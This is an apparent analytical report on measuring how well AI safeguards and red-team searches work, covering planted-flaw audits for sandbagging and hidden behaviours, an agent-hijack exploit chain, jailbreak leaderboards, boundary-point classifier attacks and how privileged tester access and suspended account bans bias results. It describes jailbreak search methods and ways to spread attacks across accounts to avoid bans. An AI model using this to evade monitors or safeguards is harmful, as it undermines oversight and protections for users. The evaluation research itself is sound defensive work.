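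Let p be the probability, before the search, that the system has a flaw of the kind in question. Let s be the detection rate, i.e. the share of planted flaws that the search finds. (Kaur's formula calls this u.) The search can come back empty because there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − p, or because it missed one, which has probability p(1 − s). These add up to 1 − ps, so after an empty search

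probability that a flaw remains = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose an evaluator searches 100 systems, of which 50 have a flaw, so p is 0.5. If s is 0.8, she finds 40 flaws and misses 10. Sixty searches find nothing, but 10 of those 60 systems, or 17%, have a flaw. If s is 0.2, she misses 40 flaws and 90 searches find nothing, so 44% of the systems where she found nothing have a flaw. With the buggy attack that found 4% of the planted flaws, that share would be 49%, almost the same as the 50% before she searched.

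The answer also depends on p. If a "flaw" means any string that jailbreaks the chatbot, p is close to 1, because at least one such string almost certainly exists for any chatbot. At p = 0.99, even if a search with a detection rate of 0.8 finds nothing, there is still a 95% chance that a flaw remains. The tester should ask a narrower question, such as whether a skilled outsider could find a universal jailbreak in a month, and plant flaws that are about as hard to find.

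She also has to estimate s from a limited number of planted flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with one kind of planted trigger. If p is 0.5, that rate leaves an 11% chance of a remaining flaw. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%, so the chance could be anywhere from 21% down to 4%. Even if she found 30 out of 30 planted flaws, her miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

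The formula assumes that every flaw the search reports is real. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, because the tester can read the answer and see whether the attack worked. The assumption is less reasonable for hidden abilities, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained two models to hide abilities and three decoys that had only harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives. A second team, which didn't know which were which, spent 160 person-hours investigating. It caught one of the two models that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three decoys.

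Without the decoys, the team's detection rate would have looked like 50%. But the team cleared none of the decoys, and the only model it did clear had a planted flaw, so its approval was no evidence that a model was sound. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities in both flawed models, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate.

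### Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones

The main objection to this method is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If a search finds 80% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones, an evaluator who starts from p = 0.5 and finds nothing will report a 17% chance that a flaw remains, when she should report 44%.

Planting a flaw often leaves traces that make it easier to find. In the Llama contest, training had shifted each model's internal representation of the tokens in its secret string, so the two best teams compared the five copies to find these shifts. For four of the models, the winning team cut the list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Someone testing a real product would seldom have several near-identical copies with different flaws. The organisers had also put the strings in 25% of the training data, although Rando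 and colleagues note that 5% is enough to plant one.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Their activations differed from the original models' even on unrelated web text, and the differences revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator that could see these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces. Ordinary training also covers many subjects, so a flaw that arises from it by accident may leave no such trace.

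Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that crude training damages a model's general abilities, and that this affects the tools evaluators use. They used a gentler method to retrain 80 small models, each with a hidden decision rule. One tool, which translates activations into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Testing this tool on a damaged model could therefore underestimate how well it works on a real product. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training may also hide a flaw better than an accident would.

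How a behaviour is planted can alone greatly change how often it is detected. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in four ways each. They trained models either on documents describing the behaviour or on conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

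At least one of the investigator's ten guesses was right 51.3% of the time when flaws were planted in the way that made them easiest to find, and 22.2% of the time for the hardest. If these were detection rates and the chance of a flaw before the search were 50%, a search that found nothing would still leave a 33% chance of a flaw in the easiest case and 44% in the hardest. The real reassurance would be weaker, because an investigator that always makes ten guesses never reports that a model has no flaws.

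The ranking of tools changed too. A tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text raised the success rate to 87% on the easiest models, but on the hardest models no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed their planted quirk equally often and found that how easily tools could identify the quirk still depended strongly on the training method, so different rates of misbehavior don't fully explain these differences. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), editing activations recovered hidden abilities as well as fine-tuning did on eleven password-locked models, but it recovered nothing from models locked by circuit-breaking, which redirects the model's internal processing every time it runs. An evaluator who tested the method only on password-locked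 models would have overestimated how well it works.

### Making the estimate more trustworthy

Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of planted flaw, since nobody knows which kinds the flaws in future models will resemble. Evaluators should report a separate detection rate for each kind. If they find nine of ten secret strings but only one of ten hidden abilities, the 50% average hides the difference. To support a claim that no practical attack exists, they should use the lowest rate among the kinds that matter.

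The people who plant the flaws should not also search for them. Someone who planted a flaw will know where to look, and may unintentionally plant only flaws that her own methods can find. The searchers should also receive some copies with no planted flaws, because people search differently when they know a flaw is present. The Llama contestants, for example, knew that every model had a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens.

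Zimmermann and colleagues' procedure is less strict about this because it was meant for debugging an attack. They recommend starting with a very hard test, making it easier until the attack nearly always passes, and then checking that random guessing does much worse. This is a sensible way to catch a broken attack, but the final score can't serve as s in the formula because the evaluator adjusted the test until the score was high.

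Those who plant the flaws also need to check that each one is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first screened 13 models from *AuditBench*. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's search method worked on all seven. If the method had also run on the other six and found nothing, its detection rate would have appeared to be 54%. Wang and colleagues suggest also checking that the model's general abilities are intact and that its answers and activations look normal. If a model fails these checks, they suggest blending its weights with the original model's, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but repairs much of the damage.

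Evaluators can test their search without planting flaws by using flaws that people discover later. Suppose an outsider reports 20 jailbreaks in the year after a release. The developer can give an archived copy of the product to searchers who haven't heard of the jailbreaks, allow them as many hours as the original search took, and count how many of the 20 they find. The resulting detection rate for natural flaws is probably too high, because the list includes only flaws that somebody managed to find. The developer must also make sure that any AI attacker used in the search finished its training before the jailbreaks became public.

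## What can only be found on the deployed product?

Some weaknesses appear only when the parts of a product work together. For example, text may reach the model by a route that bypasses a filter, or the system may be slow to ban an account that keeps sending harmful requests. A tester can't find these weaknesses on a copy that lacks one of the parts involved.

### Two flaws that looked harmless

In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's testers understand how OpenAI had built the product, and they later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security flaws. At first they thought neither would help an attacker, because other protections in the product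 blocked the way to exploit them.

They then combined the flaws with an agent hijack, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent through text it reads. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

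Testing the parts separately would probably have missed this. A software security team working without the model might have found the two flaws and dismissed them as unexploitable, as CAISI first did. A team testing only the model might have hijacked it in a simulated browser, but the simulation wouldn't have contained the two flaws, so the hijack would have looked much less serious.

Testers can't simply try every combination. A product with 20 known minor flaws has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so someone has to understand the design well enough to guess which ones can be combined. CAISI's team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents. The result also supports the lesson from T-Fuzz, because the two flaws looked like false alarms until the testers searched for a way to make them work.

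### Text that never reaches the filter

Between May and August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used special access to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let users submit or obtain harmful content without triggering moderation. OpenAI says that testing the whole product end to end was especially useful here.

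OpenAI doesn't describe the faults any further, but an invented case shows why a test of the filter alone would miss them. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests, but the company forgot to connect it to uploaded files. The filter will still score 99% when a tester sends text straight to it. If she sends requests to the product by ten routes, one of them unfiltered, she will measure an average miss rate of 10.9%. That average is also misleading, and she should report the worst route separately, because an attacker who knows about the unfiltered route will always use it.

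Testing a copy with its filters off wouldn't reveal the fault either. The copy would answer the harmful request in the file, but it would also answer harmful requests sent any other way, so she would have no reason to suspect that putting one in a file also works on the product.

### The cost of breaking four models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in California, compared how hard it is to jailbreak different companies' models through the services their customers use. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the four developers' flagship models in July 2026.

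The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

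Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The evaluators therefore tried each attack on eight requests per domain, moved those that succeeded on at least half to a second round of 24, and used all 72 requests only for attacks that passed the second round. The first round loses few good attacks, since one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it.

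| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs in the table are what the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A criminal needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable, adjusting for near-duplicates. Outside biology, this cost was also small, between $102 and $206 per domain for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that both models broke for under $300, but for Gemini this is true only on the first measure.

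The estimates also include the price of each query, so a model that costs twice as much per query looks twice as hard to break. Price differences can't explain most of the gap between Grok and Gemini, because random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini.

Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, but this result is less reassuring than it looks, because the automatic judge may be partly responsible. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, they found it had missed a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and never count as universal. The misses can't have been quite that even, because the same reasoning would cap explosives attacks at about 73%, and the team did find universal jailbreaks in that domain. Strong attacks probably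 produce fuller answers, which are easier to classify.

### What it means that two models held

The judge's errors are unlikely to explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. People also checked 200 randomly chosen responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak for either model at more than $14,200. This is a statistical bound, and nobody spent that much looking for one. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal, so by the rule of three, at most about three in 1,000 attacks drawn the same way would be. Finding one at random would therefore take at least about 330 attempts on average, and $14,200 is the estimated cost of those attempts. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of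 any one model, and it can't show which of the two models that held is stronger.

The expert's 500 attacks and the random ones shouldn't count as two independent tests of the models that resisted them, because both probed much the same weaknesses. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones (rank correlation 0.93), and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more effectively.

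All 1,500 attacks were static. The team left out adaptive searches, including GCG and the staged attack of McKenzie and colleagues, because they take so many queries to run against a live product. The attacks were also sent as ordinary chat messages, with no agent or browser involved, so the test could not have found anything like CAISI's combination. FAR.AI therefore calls its test a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks defences that competitors already use, but other attacks may still easily break one that passes.

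UK AISI's experience suggests that persistent attackers usually succeed. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken every system it had tested, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models in six months. A model that "held" has survived a particular budget and set of methods, so the result should state both.

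### Universal jailbreaks from a different search

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published five months before the leaderboard, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI carried out the kind of search that the leaderboard leaves out. They developed universal jailbreaks against the classifiers on two deployed products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The only information their automated attack used was whether the classifier flagged each query. Zhu and colleagues included this attack in their tests of jailbroken models.

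The attack required 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and required 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. People had previously spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers and found just one universal jailbreak.

Davies and colleagues then asked harmful biology questions that the search hadn't used, and scored the answers by the specific technical details they contained. Both products scored zero without the attack. With it, answers averaged 25.5% on Anthropic's product, or 68% with some basic extra prompting, and 75.6% on OpenAI's. These averages leave out empty replies, so they measure the quality of the remaining answers rather than the share of attempts that worked.

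The low costs cover only the queries. The researchers also spent months developing the method, and they used a simple human-written jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the work, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

Still, $330 is far less than FAR.AI's $14,200, and a bound on the cost of one kind of search clearly doesn't limit the cost of another. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Claude Fable 5 is a newer model and both companies have developed defences against this particular attack.

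### Tests with account bans switched off

Both searches set off many flags, and the accounts that ran them were exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues don't say how many flags there were, but if Anthropic's classifiers flagged only one query in ten, the search against them would have set off 66,000. A company that closes an account after 50 flags would have closed 1,320 accounts before that search finished.

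A product with account bans suspended is a relaxed version of the deployed system, even if every other part is real, so attacks look easier to develop than they would be for an outsider. OpenAI says that by the end of the UK testing in 2025, finding a universal jailbreak triggered so many flags that a real attacker would probably have lost their account first.

As with other universal jailbreaks, bans barely hinder someone who copies the finished attack, and an attacker can spread the search for an attack over many accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore call for research on detecting groups of fake accounts and on better ways to verify users' identities.

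The ban also has to come in time. Wang and colleagues think slow review, by people or by expensive automated systems, may be enough for harms that build up over many requests, especially if a few users cause most of them. Slow review won't help when a single answer causes the harm. If a company reviews flagged accounts once a week, an automated search that takes two days will be over before anyone looks.

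Davies and colleagues think defenders need monitoring that looks for patterns across many queries, because a filter that judges one interaction at a time is unlikely to stop an attack like theirs. Such monitoring needs its own red team to try to complete an attack without being detected. Evaluators can't test this on a copy that has no accounts or user histories.

A developer could measure the classifiers and the bans together by having the enforcement system record when it would have banned each tester, without closing the account. The developer might then report that the testers found a universal jailbreak after 660,000 queries, and that the first ban would have come after 400 queries. Readers could see that the classifiers have a weakness and that someone using one ordinary account would probably not have found it.

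### The case for testing products

Wang and colleagues argue on broader grounds that red teams should put products and the systems around them ahead of bare models. What counts as harmful depends on the use and the setting. A tool that helps novelists may need to write scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. An agent that saves a password in the browser does no harm on a personal computer, but on a public one it gives the next user access to the account. A tester who sees only the agent's click can't tell whether it was safe. Yet most of the more than 200 safety evaluations in a survey they cite tested the model and ignored how people would use it.

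One objection to testing each product against its own rules is that the results can't show whether the rules are adequate, and a company with lax rules will do well. FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids this problem by holding all four models to one standard. A single standard is fairly easy to apply to weapons and cyberattacks, where developers mostly agree about what to refuse, but would be much harder for political or sexual content.

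Even a test of the finished product usually changes something. Wang and colleagues consider it critical to isolate agents that can reach the internet, so that an attack during testing doesn't harm anyone outside. Testers then have to build an imitation of the web, and Wang and colleagues ask them to report how far it falls short of the real one.

### The costs for the tester

The tester with 200 hours will get less feedback from the product than from an open copy, and an automated search that makes up for the missing feedback may need hundreds of thousands of queries. If she works without the company's permission, she may lose her account partway through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers also have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

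The product may also change while she is testing it. FAR.AI tested four companies' models in the week of June 29, 2026, and had to test again two weeks later because three of the companies had released new ones. Results from the old versions were an imperfect guide to the new ones. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model.

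These changes make failed replays hard to interpret. If an attack from her copy fails on the product, it may never have worked there, or the company may have recently blocked it. She can partly distinguish the two by rerunning a few attacks known to work on the product alongside each batch of replays. If those stop working too, the product has probably changed.

Fixes can also be narrower than they appear. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote the published attacks but kept the underlying ideas. Many of the new versions worked on Grok and Gemini. UK AISI similarly warns that its own attack is a general search method, so a company can't remove it by patching one result.

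If the prompt a tester reported stops working, the company may have fixed the weakness or only blocked that prompt. To find out which, she should write perhaps 20 variants of the attack before she reports it, confirm that they work, and send the company only one. If most of the other 19 still work after the fix, the company only blocked the prompt.

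## How much does privileged access change the reported result?

AI companies do more for testers they trust than suspend account bans. Government testers have also seen classifier scores, policy documents and the reasoning of the models that check for misuse. If they break a product in six hours, that result doesn't show how long someone without this help would need, and nobody appears to have measured this for a commercial product.

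### What Anthropic and OpenAI provided

In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given CAISI and UK AISI model versions ranging from one with no protection to one with every safeguard switched on. The testers could therefore develop attacks on the unprotected version and then refine them against increasingly strong defences.

Besides live classifier scores, Anthropic gave the evaluators documents on the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and the specific requests it prohibits, so that they could concentrate on promising areas. The evaluators later built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

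OpenAI published its own list the same day. UK AISI had received helpful-only models, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. Its testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others, built special configurations in response to their results, and suspended account bans.

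A tester can use a score only to check whether her new wording is better. Reading the monitor's reasoning may also help her find the phrase that is still causing trouble.

OpenAI says that real attackers would have none of this help, and that some of the same failures would be much harder to discover without the access and expertise of UK AISI's testers. It doesn't estimate how much harder. Access and expertise are also separate advantages, since a skilled outsider has the expertise but not the access.

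### Which way each kind of access biases the result

The table compares a privileged tester's result with what an equally skilled outsider would find by attacking the released product.

| What the testers receive | Main effect | How the product looks |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier scores or labels | They learn something from each failed attempt | Easier to break |
| The monitor's reasoning | They learn why an attempt failed | Easier to break |
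| Policy wording and design documents | They spend less time working out what the safeguards block | Easier to break |
| Copies with some layers switched off | They can work on one layer at a time | Easier to break |
| Suspended account bans | They can send flagged messages at no cost | Easier to break |
| Safeguard prototypes | They attack a version that the developer may still change | Usually easier, sometimes harder |
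| A helpful-only model | Graders can compare each answer with a fully compliant one | Could be either |

Testing a prototype usually makes the product look easier to break than it is, because the developer strengthens the system before release, but a late change can also introduce a new fault. A grader who can compare a jailbroken answer with one from a helpful-only model may notice that an impressive jailbroken answer leaves out the important details, or that a messy one contains all of them.

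The effects of different kinds of privileged access probably don't multiply. If live scores alone made a search five times faster, and the monitor's reasoning alone did the same, having both might make it only six times faster, because they contain much of the same information.

The small size of the test biases the result in the opposite direction from privileged access. A few testers work for a few weeks, while far more people can try to break a popular product for as long as it stays on sale. A report can therefore overstate how easily one person could break the product while understating the chance that someone will break it.

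### GPT-5.5 and the missing final check

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This is reasonable, since OpenAI knows what its safeguards are meant to block, but the result covers only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI had thought of.

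OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the test, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed product kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The original attack may no longer have worked on the released product, and a new one might have taken much more or much less time.

### Every round on GPT-5.6

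OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on the next model. UK AISI's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the model appeared to keep its full hacking ability on public benchmarks.

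OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before the launch in July 2026, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Four private organisations had also tested the safeguards for more than a month, with access to live labels and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 processor-hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best attack on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved normally. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

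That final 0% comes from replaying a static attack that OpenAI had already studied when it made the changes. UK AISI's testers looked for new attacks after each set of changes and kept finding them. Their result better shows whether someone could still break the product, but because they had privileged access, it is a poor estimate of how long that would take.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the same month, lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two models that withstood its attacks. FAR.AI's testers had only a customer's access, except that bans were suspended. UK AISI's extra access may not explain why it succeeded, because its testers could also adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's attacks were static. The two tests probably also differed in their requests and in what counted as success. A skilled person who adapted her attacks might have broken the model within days without any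 special access.

As of October 26, 2026, UK AISI's blog lists no tests of the safeguards on Claude Fable or the GPT-6 models. A September post on GPT-6 Astra is about the model's behavior in simulations, not its safeguards. The institute may still have tested those safeguards, since its GPT-5.6 results appeared in OpenAI's system card without their own blog post.

### What six hours could mean for an outsider

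Let r be the slowdown from losing privileged access:

r = hours needed without the access / hours needed with it.

Suppose testers with access need six hours on average, and equally skilled outsiders need r times as long. If r is 3, the outsiders need 18 hours, which one person could fit into a long weekend. If r is 100, they need 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work.

The tester from the earlier examples has 200 hours and no special access. If successful attacks occur at a constant average rate, she will almost certainly break the product when r is 3. When r is 100, her chance is 28%, so she will probably report that the product withstood 200 hours of attack. A team with privileged access could report that the same product broke in six hours, and both reports would be correct.

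A large slowdown protects a product less when many people attack it. A hundred people who each try for six hours spend 600 hours in total. Even at r = 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds, or somewhat less if they all try the same ideas.

The slowdown also determines how much a developer gains by fixing jailbreaks quickly. Suppose the developer blocks each jailbreak a week after an attacker finds it, and the attacker then starts from scratch, working 40 hours a week. At r = 3, he needs about three days to find each new jailbreak and has a working one 69% of the time. At r = 100, he needs 15 weeks and has a working one 6% of the time. A real attacker would learn from earlier attempts, so both percentages are probably too low.

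This assumes that six hours is an average. If it is the result of a single search, luck may have played a large part. Under the same constant-rate assumption, one success after six hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours, at 95% confidence. Even someone who knew r exactly could say little about outsiders from that one result.

### Comparing times between products

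Davies of UK AISI calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". On one model, his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Breaking the latest models from different companies took them from 30 minutes to five hours.

If r is around 10, a difference in access could produce a tenfold gap in the time needed to break two equally robust products. If testers break one company's product in 30 minutes with live scores and another's in five hours without them, the second product may be no stronger than the first. The times are comparable only if the testers had similar access to both products.

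The slowdown also depends on the attack. Davies's team broke one older model in ten minutes with a public attack they already knew. An outsider who knew the same attack would have been about as fast, so r was probably close to 1. If the testers had access to scores and monitor reasoning, it would have saved them much more time in the seven-hour search on a newer model. Stronger safeguards may therefore increase r, in which case figures from privileged tests will increasingly understate how long outsiders need.

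### A trial to measure the slowdown

To measure r directly, an experimenter would have equally skilled people attack the same product with and without privileged access. One person can't do both, because she can't forget a jailbreak she has already found. The experimenter therefore needs two products, both kept unchanged during the trial.

Each red-teamer attacks one product with privileged access and the other without it. The experimenter randomly chooses which product comes with access and which the red-teamer attacks first. For each red-teamer, she divides the hours needed without access by the hours needed with it.

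Suppose Ana breaks product 1 in 5 hours with access and product 2 in 100 hours without it, a ratio of 20. Ben breaks product 2 in 10 hours with access and product 1 in 50 hours without it, a ratio of 5. Ana's ratio is too high because she attacked the harder product without access, and Ben's is too low because he attacked it with access. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root cancels the difference in difficulty between the products and gives r = 10.

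Two red-teamers aren't enough, because luck affects search times so much. With 12, the estimate would probably be within a factor of about three of the true value. That precision would easily distinguish a threefold slowdown from a 100-fold one, though not from an eightfold one.

Some testers without access will run out of time. If the limit is 200 hours, the experimenter should record their searches as "more than 200 hours" and use statistical methods designed for incomplete times. Leaving these searches out could badly distort the result. Suppose testers without access need 600 hours on average, but those who finish within 200 hours average about 95. If testers with access average six hours, the slowdown would appear to be 16-fold when it is really 100-fold.

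Choosing the red-teamers would be harder than analysing the results. OpenAI values testers who have worked on several launches because they already know its safeguards and how it classifies harmful requests. These testers would still benefit from their earlier access after losing it, so the trial would underestimate r. The experimenter would need similarly skilled people who have never had privileged access to either company's safeguards.

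Twelve people working 200 hours each without access and perhaps ten hours each with it would need at most about 2,500 hours in total. That is about half the 5,000 or more hours of testing that OpenAI reported for its biological safeguards in 2025, so a large developer could do this much testing.

An AI attacker would be cheaper than a human one, and the experimenter could start each attempt with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier ones. AI attackers could therefore attack the same product hundreds of times, with and without privileged access. But they may gain more or less from the access than people do. The experimenter could test this by running the human trial on the same two products.

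The trial should log bans without enforcing them, because otherwise the result would combine the benefit of seeing classifier scores with the effect of having to replace banned accounts. With more participants, the experimenter could give some people only the scores and others only the policy documents. The developer would then learn which information is most worth sharing with testers and most worth hiding from attackers.

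A company that can't run a full trial could begin each outside test with a period of ordinary access. If the testers find nothing in 50 hours but break the product six hours after receiving the scores and documents, that is some evidence that the privileged access helped. It is a weak basis for estimating r, because the testers may have learned a lot about the product in the first 50 hours.

A slowdown measured on one product may also not apply to another, since some products give outsiders more feedback. When certain classifiers in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol detect possible harm, the product pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it, and a customer might notice the pause. OpenAI also lets users easily retry prompts on a less capable model when the safeguards interfere, which may reveal that a safeguard intervened. Outsiders who can observe such signs already have a little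 of the information that privileged testers receive, so lacking privileged access should slow them down less.

### How severity scales treat the search

When it made Claude Fable 5 available again, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- On how many different offensive tasks does it work?
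- How much effort and skill does he need to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could he obtain the technique?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools offer stays at level 0, whatever its other scores.

The slowdown should matter most for the last question, which Anthropic calls discoverability. A jailbreak gets full marks if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted tester has kept it confidential. So a jailbreak that a government team found in six hours and kept confidential would score zero, even if outsiders could find it in 18 hours.

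This makes some sense for rating one jailbreak, because attackers can't use a technique they don't have. It is less helpful for judging the product. UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 like those it had reported, and readers would learn little from separate ratings about how soon an outsider might find the next one. Evaluators who use the scale also need to report how much effort a new search takes and what access the searchers had.

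Anthropic's scale also lets reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. If they based the discoverability score on how long a privileged team took, and a later trial showed that outsiders need 100 times as long, they would have to redo the calculation to correct the level.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own rating system, which resembles CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria describe what someone can do with a jailbreak they already have, so they can't replace a measure of the search for one either.

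An agreed scale could still help with disputes between testers and companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity and don't promise to act on them. If a tester had privileged access, the company can reply that nobody else would have found the jailbreak. Neither side can settle that argument without an estimate of r.

### What a report should disclose

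Until someone measures the slowdown, evaluators can at least publish what a reader would need to judge it. A report on a safeguard test should state:

- what the testers could see, including scores, labels, monitor reasoning and documents, and when they received each;
- which layers were off, whether bans were suspended, and when the first ban would have come;
- the date and configuration of the version they attacked, and whether the attacks still worked on the released one;
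- the hours of skilled work, queries and computing for every search, including those that failed;
- any jailbreaks, software or knowledge of the safeguards that the testers brought from earlier projects;
- who chose the harmful requests, how many had to succeed for a jailbreak to count as universal, and who judged the answers;
- what the developer changed afterwards, and whether anyone then searched for new attacks or only replayed the old ones.

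Failed searches are easy to leave out of a report, but omitting them can greatly change the result. If a team ran ten searches, one of which succeeded after six hours while the other nine each failed after 40, it spent 366 hours to find one jailbreak. A report that mentioned only the successful search would make the product look about 60 times easier to break.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 test clearly states that UK AISI had access to the monitor's reasoning, the policy wording and live labels, and that real attackers wouldn't have the labels. It is much vaguer about effort. It mentions "several rounds" and jailbreaks "often developed within hours", but doesn't give the number of hours, queries or flagged messages.

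Developers have some reason to be careful about publishing how long a jailbreak took, because a very short time might encourage people to try. OpenAI also keeps parts of its internal safeguards report private to avoid helping attackers. But attackers would learn almost nothing about how a jailbreak works from the number of hours and queries, and OpenAI had already published the more discouraging fact that UK AISI succeeded in every round.
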